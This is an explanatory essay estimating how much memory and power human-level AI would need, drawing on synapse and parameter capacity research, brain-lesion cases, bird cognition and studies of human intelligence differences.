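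Better measurements of synapses are therefore unlikely to show that a phone or laptop has enough memory. Even at less than one bit each, 100 trillion synapses would hold more data than any laptop can store. Anyone who argues that a small memory is enough has to argue that most synapses don't hold separate pieces of knowledge.

### How much a person learns

An alternative to counting synapses is to measure what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an essay by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, recommends this approach because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows how many of its synapses contribute to memory. Merkle cites the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 used memory experiments to estimate that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. That is 125 megabytes, and a phone can hold many times that amount.

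A more recent survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found that people type, move, perceive and remember at about 10 bits a second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person resolves each second. A very fast typist, for instance, produces about ten characters a second, but each carries only about one bit because the context makes most letters easy to guess. The force of each keystroke doesn't count towards the rate, since it doesn't change the text.

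Someone who stored 10 bits every second, day and night, for 25 years would accumulate 7.9 billion bits, or about 1 GB. This is too high in one respect, because nobody stores everything they do. But it could also be far too low, because people learn things that they never express in a task. They can recognise thousands of faces and places that they couldn't describe, and their senses deliver much more than 10 bits a second. The brain may also have to adjust many connections to improve a single decision. The rate at which people act therefore doesn't firmly limit how much they store.

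Neither estimate includes what people are born with, which a machine would also need. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can add at most about 0.75 GB.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes reached his limit of about 10 GB by comparing people with language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Byrnes guessed that engineers could compress it to about 100 GB. He also guessed that it would still hold 100 times as much as any person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, which leaves the person with about 1 GB of such knowledge. He thinks this knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 GB. Storing that much in 25 years would take 100 bits a second, which struck him as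 rather fast.

The factor of 100 is the weakest part of this estimate, because Byrnes did not base it on a measurement. One commenter objected that he had assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language requires. The rest of the cortex might also hold far more information than the language areas. Byrnes answers that AI systems already recognise speech, analyse images and control robots at least decently, and he believes that each of these systems would compress to less than 1 GB.

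Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 GB because a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text would take about 3 GB with sensible compression, and possibly much more. Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. The new limit is deliberately cautious, and an AI wouldn't need Peek's memory to do a scientist's work. But 100 GB is about four times the memory of an RTX 4090. Byrnes kept his forecast because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

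### Why synapses could outnumber bits

If Byrnes is right, the brain uses between a hundred and a thousand synapses for each bit it has learned. He and others offer several reasons why a brain might use so many.

The brain repeats some circuits. The visual cortex, for example, has hundreds of thousands of patches, each handling a small part of the view and probably having to learn for itself how to detect an edge. A computer program can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole image. Byrnes has no example as clear outside the visual cortex, which is only 18% of the human cortex.

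Neurons are also unreliable. They fire at random and sometimes die, so a brain needs to spread important information over many synapses. Byrnes speculates that ten neighbouring synapses might act as one connection. Digital memory is reliable enough to need much less redundancy.

A synapse computes as well as stores, which is perhaps its most important difference from computer memory. A computer can keep a bit in one place and send it to every calculation that uses it, but a synapse acts only on the neuron it touches. If a thousand calculations in different parts of the brain depend on the same bit, the brain may need a thousand synapses to store it.

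The last reason is that spare capacity helps learning. Byrnes pictures the brain as keeping track of a vast number of minor hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Similarly, AI researchers have found that training a large network and then compressing it usually works better than training a small one from the start. Unlike the other reasons, this one could apply to a machine as much as to a brain. A device that only ran a finished system could do without the spare capacity, but human-level AI has to learn new work, so it might need much more memory than its current knowledge takes up. Byrnes guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve these minor hypotheses. If so, they would take up little of the machine's processing time, but it would still need memory to store them.

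### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell agrees that the brain probably stores far less than its synapse count suggests, but denies that this helps. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that a compact store of information always takes more computation to use. One of his examples is a three-dimensional scene in computer graphics. A small neural network can hold the whole scene, but the computer has to run the entire network to find the colour of a single point. Storing the scene in a large, well-organised table takes more memory but lets the computer go almost straight to the entry it needs.

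Cannell thinks language models and the brain's language areas do much the same computation in different ways. A model like GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every word, while the brain has many more synapses but uses only a small fraction of them at any moment. On this view, squeezing a person's knowledge into 10 GB would produce a system that runs slower and uses more energy.

Byrnes replies that if the brain's extra synapses saved computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 to do a similar amount of thinking. He estimates that the language areas do about 3 trillion operations in the third of a second that a thought might take, while GPT-3 does about 0.3 trillion for a comparable step. Cannell puts GPT-3's figure at about 0.8 trillion and the brain's at 0.3 to 3 trillion, which makes them roughly equal. He adds that the brain learned from perhaps a hundredth as much text as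 GPT-3.

These numbers are too rough to decide the question, and they depend on equating one step of GPT-3 with one human thought. Cannell's general principle does have support from the many recent language models that use a "mixture of experts", which stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each word. Their designers accept a larger memory in return for less computation, which is the trade that Cannell attributes to the brain. But engineers can choose how far to take it, and his argument doesn't show that they would need as many as 100 trillion parameters.

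### Bits in a parameter

For language models, researchers can measure storage directly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) did this by training models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model could improve only by memorising them. The paper measured the amount memorised as the number of bits the model saved in describing the data. As the researchers added data, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

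Doubling the precision of the models' parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the information stored in each parameter only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. Most of the space a parameter takes up therefore holds no learned information, which suggests a lot of room for compression. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold at most 79 GB of learned information, so Byrnes's guess that it would compress to about 100 GB looks reasonable.

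Other experiments have given lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found models store about 2 bits per parameter when they learn invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2 bits, for small sets of parameters added to an already trained model, though longer training might have raised this. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorise random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the model, the training and the kind of data, but a parameter and a synapse seem to hold broadly similar amounts of information.

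The table converts the estimates for a human brain into parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each.

| Basis of the estimate | Information | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's memory experiments | 0.125 GB | 0.3 to 0.5 billion |
| 10 bits a second for 25 years | 1 GB | 2 to 4 billion |
| Byrnes, 2023 limit | 10 GB | 22 to 40 billion |
| Byrnes, 2024 limit | 100 GB | 220 to 400 billion |
| 100 trillion synapses at 0.8 bits | 10 TB | 22 to 40 trillion |
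| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 130 to 240 trillion |

If engineers round each parameter to four bits, as they often do for small devices, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. Models of the sizes in the first two rows then fit in a phone's working memory. A model at Byrnes's 2023 limit needs 11 to 20 GB, which a good laptop can hold, and one at his 2024 limit needs 110 to 200 GB, which is as much as the largest laptops can hold, or more. Rounding can destroy some of what a model has stored, so the memory requirements may be higher.

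What a model can do also depends on more than how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 TB of text. By their measure, it could memorise at most 3.6 GB, about a two-thousandth of that text. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace those passages with general patterns that applied to many of them. A mind that has found good patterns can therefore work with much less memory than it would need to store all its experience.

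Isolated facts don't compress in this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia. But a laptop can keep such facts as ordinary text instead of in parameters and look them up, as people do with books.

### Keeping parameters in flash

Flash storage could solve the capacity problem. A phone with 256 GB of flash has room for 400 billion parameters at four bits each, so even Byrnes's higher limit would fit. But a phone reads its flash at only a few gigabytes a second, less than a tenth as fast as it reads its working memory. If a model used all of its parameters for every word, and 10 GB of them sat in flash, a phone that read 4 GB a second would take two and a half seconds per word, whereas people speak two or three words a second.

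Flash would work better for a system that needed only a small part of its knowledge at a time, and Byrnes argues that human memory is like this. He imagines a woman who shows a friend a painting and asks what it reminds him of. The friend has no idea until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, then sees the likeness at once. If his brain had searched all its memories for a match, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of what people know stays inactive until something they are thinking about points to it.

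A phone could imitate this by keeping its most-used parameters in working memory and fetching others when the subject changed. At 4 GB a second, it could load 1 GB, or 1% of Byrnes's higher limit, in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person might pause to remember something. This would work only if the system could predict which parameters it needed and then keep using them for a while. A mixture-of-experts model may use different parameters for each word, in which case the phone would spend most of its time waiting for data from flash.

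Learning is harder to fit into this scheme. Flash cells wear out after a few thousand rewrites or fewer, which hardly matters for knowledge the system stores once and reads many times. But Byrnes imagines that the brain constantly adjusts its confidence in a vast number of hypotheses. A system that did this would have to keep the confidence levels it changed most often in working memory.

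## Which parts of the brain general intelligence needs

Besides thinking, the human brain controls breathing, moves the hands and identifies smells. A machine that only had to reason, use language and plan might omit many of these other functions and run on less than the brain's 20 watts. How much less depends on which parts of the brain those abilities need. The best evidence comes from people who lack large parts of their brains and from animals with much smaller brains.

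### Most of the neurons, little of the energy

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, holds most of the brain's neurons. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted cell nuclei in the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) gives a more cautious figure for the cerebellum of over 50 billion, more than twice as many as the cortex has.

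| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of weight | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and white matter | 16 billion | 82% | about 80% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 10% | about 10%, at most 20% |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | 8% | about 10% |

The neuron counts and weights are from Azevedo and colleagues. The energy share of the cortex and white matter follows from the ATP budget that Tonielli and colleagues use. The split of the remainder assumes that a gram of cerebellum uses about as much energy as an average gram of brain.

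Even if the cerebellum used all the remaining energy, each of its neurons would use only about a seventeenth as much as a neuron in the cortex. Nearly all neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the body and receive only about four inputs each. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses and much more membrane, so it uses far more energy pumping out sodium.

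A designer who left out the cerebellum would drop about 80% of the brain's neurons but save only 2 to 4 of its 20 watts. Most of the power goes to the cortex and its wiring, so any large saving has to come from there.

### Life without a cerebellum

A few people grow up without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant who learned that she had none at 55, when she saw doctors about back pain. She had fallen often all her life, and doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two. The other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, had very slurred speech, and his mother had taken him out of school after fifth grade. Leck and Pickett give no test scores for either patient, but both had evidently learned skilled work.

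Other patients have had more trouble. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old married mother with mild mental impairment, whose speech nobody could understand until she was six and who first walked unaided at seven. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes one adult with a mild intellectual disability and another with a moderate one. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man with almost no cerebellum, who had severe delays in movement, thinking and emotional development as a child but improved over the years.

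Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, reviewed the published cases of cerebellar agenesis and found everything from normal intelligence to severe deficits in planning, attention and language. Some of the worst-affected patients had other abnormalities. The girl they followed from age 5 to 15, whose abilities declined in adolescence, also had a malformed cortex and epilepsy. Published cases can also miss both severe and mild forms of the condition, because many babies with it die early and adults with mild symptoms may never have a brain scan.

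Old anecdotes have made cerebellar agenesis sound more harmless than it is. A man known as H.C. died in 1939 at 76, and anatomists discovered that he had no cerebellum only when they dissected his body. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed the stories of H.C.'s normal motor skills as a medical myth. *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010) disputes this with new information about H.C.'s health and employment. Fiez and Stoodley write that in every well-studied case, the person had both motor and cognitive impairments.

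Fiez and Stoodley suggest that the cerebellum helps the cortex to learn by predicting what will happen next and correcting the prediction when it fails. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks it is mainly "a massive workaround" for the slowness of signals between neurons, in which case a silicon machine could do without one because its signals travel far faster. If Fiez and Stoodley are right, the machine needs some other way to do the same job, or it will learn more slowly. The answer changes the power budget by only 2 to 4 watts.

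### Half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the brain's two hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who had had this operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. On tests where the population averages 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, the six scored from 91 to 118 for verbal comprehension. They scored lower, from 72 to 95, for perceptual organisation, which covers tasks such as completing visual patterns. *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) reports an average overall IQ of 94 for three adults without a working right hemisphere, all of whom had finished high school.

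These results come close to showing that half a cortex is enough for ordinary adult intelligence. But Kliemann and colleagues chose people who functioned unusually well, and most patients do worse. In *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (2004), Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues tested nearly everyone who had the operation at the Johns Hopkins Hospital over three decades. Average IQ was 73 for children with Rasmussen syndrome, a disease that inflames one hemisphere, 78 for those with a stroke or malformed blood vessels, and 37 for those whose cortex had developed abnormally.

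The operation itself explains little of the children's low average IQ. Pulsifer and colleagues had IQ scores from before and after surgery for 53 of the children. The scores of 34 changed by less than 15 points, and of the other 19, 11 fell and 8 rose. Years of seizures or disease had therefore done most of the damage before surgery, and the disease may also have affected the remaining hemisphere. So the low averages don't show that a healthy hemisphere is too small for normal intelligence. The removed hemisphere had often stopped doing much useful work, so the stable scores don't show that half of a healthy brain is unnecessary either.

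More recent data look similar. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) presented preliminary results for 35 people with IQs from 42 to 98. Those who had lost the right hemisphere averaged 81, and those who had lost the left, which handles language in most people, averaged 63. The sample left out patients who couldn't speak, so the true averages are probably lower.

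A single hemisphere also seems to run short of room. Neuropsychologists call it "crowding" when a surviving hemisphere takes over language and loses some of its ability at other tasks. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people after surgery to disconnect their hemispheres. Those with crowding had a median verbal IQ of 85.5 and a median nonverbal IQ of 64.5, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 for the rest. Bisten and colleagues used a gap between the two scores to identify crowding, so the size of that gap proves little. The pattern still suggests that people kept their language partly by giving up other abilities, which they wouldn't need to do if the cortex had plenty of spare capacity.

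When a child loses a hemisphere early, the other one reorganises and can learn to handle language, even if the lost hemisphere would normally have done most of that work. These cases are therefore better evidence of how much cortex a person needs than of which parts. They can't show that the missing regions are irrelevant to thought, because other regions may have taken over their work. Damage in adulthood gives the brain less opportunity to reorganise, though people can still do well. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke and the disconnection of one hemisphere, although he had spent decades learning with both before the stroke.

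Test scores are a better guide than brain scans to how well the remaining half works. Kliemann and colleagues found that the usual networks of regions were intact in their six participants, with stronger links than normal between networks. But *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these networks stays active even in a hemisphere that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain. Normal-looking network activity is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks normally.

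None of these studies measured how much power a brain with one hemisphere uses. The cortex and white matter use about 80% of the brain's energy, so removing half of them would cut its power use by roughly 40%, from 20 watts to 12. The reduction would be smaller if the remaining half worked harder to compensate, and smaller still if the operation only disconnected a hemisphere. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, the disconnected hemispheres of two patients still received 37% and 76% of the normal blood flow, although they no longer contributed to anything the patients did.

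### Small brains and flattened brains

Some healthy people have brains much lighter than the average of 1,400 grams. The novelist Anatole France won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1921, and his brain weighed 1,017 grams when he died in 1924 at age 80. At the usual rate of energy use per gram, it would have used about 12 to 15 watts. Brains shrink with age, so his was probably heavier when he wrote his best-known books.

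The most striking claims concern hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. Around 1980 the British paediatrician John Lorber described patients who seemed to have lost most of their brains but had normal or high intelligence. *Discrepancy between cerebral structure and cognitive functioning* (Nahm et al., 2017) lists several of them. Fluid appeared to fill 50% to 90% of these patients' skulls. They included a mathematics student, a woman with "virtually no cerebral mantle" and an IQ of 118, a seven-year-old boy with an IQ of 128, and a young adult with a verbal IQ of 144.

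Other neurologists doubted that Lorber could tell from early brain scans how much tissue was left. If these people really thought with a tenth of a normal brain, two watts might be enough for high intelligence, but slow pressure can squeeze and stretch the brain without destroying most of its neurons. A thin layer can also contain more tissue than it seems to, because hydrocephalus often enlarges the head. A round skull with a volume of two litres, lined with tissue one centimetre thick, would look mostly empty on a scan, but the tissue would have a volume of about 670 millilitres, roughly half that of a normal brain.

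In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a less spectacular case with better scans, a French civil servant whose skull was largely full of fluid. He was married with two children and lived independently despite a badly distorted brain, but his IQ was 75, so his case is not evidence that a brain can lose most of its tissue without losing ability. The hydrocephalus cases can't support a figure in watts until somebody measures the neurons, or at least the energy use, of a patient like Lorber's mathematician.

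### What birds do with a fraction of a watt

Crows and parrots have far smaller brains than any healthy person. A raven's weighs about 14 grams, a hundredth of a human's. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found that they were packed much more tightly than in mammals. The raven had 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex. A blue-and-yellow macaw had 1.9 billion, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, though the monkey's brain is more than three times as heavy.

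Birds' neurons also seem to use less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues scanned pigeons in 2022 and calculated that the average pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian one. If ravens' neurons use as little glucose, a raven's brain runs on about 0.2 watts.

On that power, corvids (the crow family) do things that biologists once thought only apes could do. New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from twigs to pull grubs out of wood. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens would choose a tool and keep it for a task they expected up to 17 hours later. Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg, could name about 50 objects and identify quantities up to six. Some of these feats may need less foresight than they appear to. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated animal that learned only by association could reproduce much of the ravens'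 planning behavior.

A raven's brain shows that flexible problem-solving is possible on a fraction of a watt, but ravens fall well short of human-level intelligence. No crow or parrot has learned a language with grammar, followed a long argument, or built on the discoveries of earlier generations as people do in science.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a bolder conclusion in a 2018 interview quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thought very cheap AI systems at about the level of crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He also found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both "pretty badly". He compared this to chess, where a program can outplay any human while using much less computation than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked the chess claim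 and thought it plausible. He estimated that a superhuman chess program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, whereas a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise it millions of times. Christiano acknowledged that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows by how much. His suggestion also depends on engineers finding a design that evolution never produced, so the crow's small brain is not evidence that they will.

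The pigeon result is more relevant to the brain's 20-watt power use. If human neurons used a third as much glucose, the brain would need about 7 watts, which suggests that 20 watts isn't the minimum even for living tissue. But this estimate ignores that signals travel much further in a human brain than in a pigeon's. Longer axons use more energy, so bird neurons might lose part of their advantage in a brain of human size.

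### What a designer could leave out

Byrnes thinks a machine could skip some of what the brain does, such as processing smells, but guesses that this would save only about a factor of two. The people with one hemisphere fit that guess quite well. Those who do best have roughly average verbal ability on an estimated 12 watts. They have also lost some abilities that a computer wouldn't need, since the operation usually leaves them weak on one side of the body and blind in half of their visual field.

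The saving would be much larger if managing the body takes most of the brain's energy, as Theriault told Quanta Magazine. But the brainstem and hypothalamus, which do most of the routine work, such as controlling the heartbeat, are small. They belong to the last row of the table, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the brain's energy. If managing the body takes most of the energy, most of that work must happen in the cortex, which people also use to reason. That would fit Theriault's idea that much of the energy goes to prediction.

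Leaving out whole sensory areas would save fairly little power. The visual cortex makes up 18% of the human cortex, so a machine without it would save about 3 of the brain's 20 watts. Even that may be an overestimate, because in people born blind the same region responds to braille and spoken language. The tissue can evidently do work other than vision, some of which might be useful to a mind that only reads.

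Many neuroscientists think abstract thought reuses the circuits for perception and movement, in which case a designer couldn't remove them without damaging reasoning. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, review experiments, many of them on animals, that support part of this view. While an animal prepares to act, its motor cortex, cerebellum and frontal cortex all help hold the plan, and the motor cortex does so in patterns of activity that don't reach the muscles. The hippocampus, which tracks where an animal is, also represents where it intends to go. These findings are good evidence that planning a movement uses the circuits for movement, but much weaker evidence that planning a mathematical proof does.

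Studies of brain damage suggest that adults can reason without working language areas. In a 2016 review, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley described people who had lost nearly all their language after a stroke but could still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what others were thinking. These patients had learned to reason while they still had language, though, so a machine that has to learn new tasks might need connections that an expert no longer uses.

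A single hemisphere runs on 12 watts. A machine equivalent to one hemisphere, with components that used as little energy as a pigeon's neurons, would run on 4 watts, about what a phone can sustain. No known animal combines these two reductions in power, and the crowding in people with one hemisphere suggests that they are already close to the limit of what that much cortex can do.

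## Differences in human intelligence at nearly the same power

John von Neumann co-founded game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical foundation, and wrote the report that set out the basic design of most modern computers. As far as anyone knows, his brain ran on about 20 watts, like everybody else's. People who expect a lot from small computers often mention him. They argue that if one brain can discover so much more than another on the same power, organisation matters more than watts, and better algorithms could get far more out of the same hardware.

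It is hard to dispute that the brain's existence proof covers more than average ability, because whatever von Neumann could do is possible on about 20 watts. The rest of the argument needs evidence that more capable brains use about the same power, and a way to tell how much more they do with it.

### Brain size and test scores

Larger brains generally use more energy, but more intelligent people have only slightly larger brains on average. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, totalling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ (0.24 squared).

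The correlation depends somewhat on how researchers select and combine studies. Three earlier meta-analyses found correlations of 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31. When Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis in many defensible ways, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Better tests give higher correlations, and the figure was 0.31 for healthy people who took the most thorough ones. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) avoided combining different studies by using one large British sample, and found a correlation of 0.28 among 18,426 people aged 44 to 81.

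Among people of the same sex, brain volume typically varies by about 8% either side of the average. With a correlation of 0.28 between brain volume and IQ, a person with an IQ of 145, which fewer than one in 500 people reach, would on average have a brain 6% or 7% larger than normal. By a rough calculation, that brain would run on a little over 21 watts at the usual rate of energy use per gram.

Even this extra watt may not be necessary. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, but Cox and colleagues report little or no difference between the sexes in average intelligence. They also found that several brain measurements together, including the volume and condition of the white matter, accounted for only 5.4% of the differences in test scores among middle-aged people and 13.6% among older ones. The brain's overall structure therefore doesn't explain most of the differences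 in people's scores.

### The neural efficiency hypothesis

Brain size is only an indirect guide to power, but a few researchers have measured glucose use directly. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while they solved Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. The scans used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive form of sugar through the brain. Volunteers with higher scores used less glucose. Haier concluded that intelligence depends on how efficiently a brain works rather than how hard, which is now called the neural efficiency hypothesis.

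But only eight people did the puzzles, so the correlations, which ranged from about −0.4 to −0.8 in different parts of the brain, are very unreliable. A later PET study found that people with Down's syndrome and people with other intellectual disabilities both used more glucose in the cortex than people of average intelligence. It attributed this to the brain's failure to remove surplus synapses during childhood. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, warn that such patients may differ from healthy people in many other ways.

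Some studies have found the opposite. Goriounova and Mansvelder (2019), in *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, describe one in which Jeremy Gray and colleagues scanned people during a difficult memory task. Those with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) were more accurate and had more activity in the frontal and parietal cortex, not less. A 2009 review by Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink suggests a way to reconcile the findings. More intelligent people tend to show less brain activity on easy and moderately difficult tasks, but may show more on very hard ones. This may be because the easy tasks take them little effort and other people give up on the hard ones.

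Even if Haier was right, the saving would be small, because demanding tasks add only about 5% to the brain's energy use. Someone who needed half the usual increase would save about half a watt. The PET studies therefore give little reason to think that a brilliant person's brain could run on much less than 20 watts, though they fit the weaker claim that it needs no more power than an ordinary one.

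### Neurons and wiring

If power barely differs between people, something else must explain their differences in intelligence, perhaps their neurons and the connections between them. Genç and colleagues used scans that track the movement of water to estimate how densely nerve fibres fill the cortex and how much they branch in two groups of 259 and 498 young adults. In both groups, people with higher intelligence test scores tended to have slightly sparser and less branched fibres, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.21. The researchers suggest that having fewer surplus connections reduces noise and saves energy, but they did not measure energy use.

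A study of individual neurons seems at first to contradict this. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) examined healthy cortex that surgeons had removed from 46 patients to reach diseased tissue underneath. In the 25 patients whose neurons could be reconstructed, IQ correlated with the total length of a neuron's dendrites (0.51) and their number of branches (0.46). Neurons from patients with higher IQs also produced faster spikes. During rapid firing, spikes kept 84% of their initial speed in patients with IQs above 100, compared with 74% in the others.

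Goriounova and colleagues suggest that the two studies could both be right if abler people have larger neurons that are less tightly packed. Larger neurons might not save energy, though, because longer dendrites have more membrane to pump sodium across. The correlation of 0.51 may also be too high. The researchers reconstructed only two neurons from a typical patient, and the first study to compare IQ with brain volume on MRI scans also found a correlation of 0.51, but the largest meta-analysis found about half that.

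Good organisation can also take extra energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a study of 29 people by the neuroscientist Edward Bullmore and his colleagues. The people with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. Direct links between distant areas need long axons, and fast links need thick ones. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Bullmore concluded that an intelligent brain can't simply minimise its wiring. An engineer designing a chip might face the same conflict, because the most capable arrangement may not use the least power.

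### One circuit before and after learning

Comparisons between people can't separate the effect of organisation from the effects of other differences between their brains. A better test follows the same brain while it learns. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) did this in mice in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, using a fluorescent sensor that measures glucose inside neurons. The signal falls when a neuron burns glucose faster than it takes it in.

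Thirsty mice learned to find water in a maze. Within three attempts, the time they needed fell from more than a minute to less than 20 seconds. On the first attempt, glucose fell sharply in neurons of the hippocampus, but on later attempts it fell much less, even after the researchers allowed for the shorter runs. When the researchers blocked the shortest route after 15 attempts, the mice again needed more than a minute and their glucose use rebounded. Glucose use stayed low while a mouse ran down the familiar corridor towards the new obstacle, then rose as the mouse came back along the same corridor to look for another route.

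A second experiment tested a skill that takes longer to learn. Over four days, mice practised reaching through a slit for a pellet of water gel, and their success rate rose from 20% to 50%. With practice, each successful reach used less glucose in the motor cortex. Overall neural activity there did not change significantly, so the lower glucose use didn't come from an obvious drop in firing.

This is good evidence that a circuit can come to do the same job with less energy when only its organisation changes. Haier had reported a similar result in people in 1992. After one or two months of practice at Tetris, eight volunteers scored more than seven times as high as before, while their cortex used less glucose.

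Learning itself takes energy, which complicates the mouse results. When Xue and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks a receptor needed for learning, the initial rise in glucose use disappeared and the mice didn't improve. When they stopped neurons from making new proteins after each session, the mice learned more slowly and their glucose use stayed high. Some of the later drop in glucose use may therefore have happened only because the neurons had finished rewiring themselves. A machine that has to keep learning new work, as a human-level AI would, could not avoid using energy to learn.

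The size of the saving is also unknown. The sensor shows relative changes rather than joules, some of the comparisons used only three or four mice, and each recording covered a small part of the brain.

### How much more does a genius think?

Even if two people's brains use exactly the same power, it is hard to say how much more thinking one of them does. IQ tests can't answer this, because they only rank people. The ranking is quite reliable, according to Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, since different sets of tests put people in much the same order. But a person with an IQ of 150 doesn't do one and a half times as much thinking as a person with an IQ of 100. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a similar problem for claims about machines, whose intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a linear scale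 to measure it.

Achievements are easier to count, but they can make differences in ability look larger than they are. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley tried to explain why a few scientists publish many times more papers than their colleagues. He pointed out that a paper requires several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, solving it, and writing up the result, and that their effects multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

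Achievements also depend on time and collaborators. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem uses ten times as much energy on it as one who spends a year, even though their brains draw the same power. Collaboration adds the power of other brains. Von Neumann wrote his book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and his report on computer design drew on the work of the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly.

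Games offer a better scale, because a player's rating predicts how often they will win. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses chess to argue that people's abilities differ widely. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion, and a player should score about ten times as much as an opponent rated 400 points lower. Computers took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 as engineers improved both the hardware and the programs, but human players at both ratings have brains that run on 20 watts.

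Much of the difference between human chess players comes from practice. That doesn't weaken the case for better algorithms, which doesn't depend on whether a brain's organisation comes from genes or training. But chess may not be typical. One contributor to *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* points out that people seem to differ much more at distinctively human activities, such as programming or writing fiction, than at things other animals also do, such as navigating a maze.

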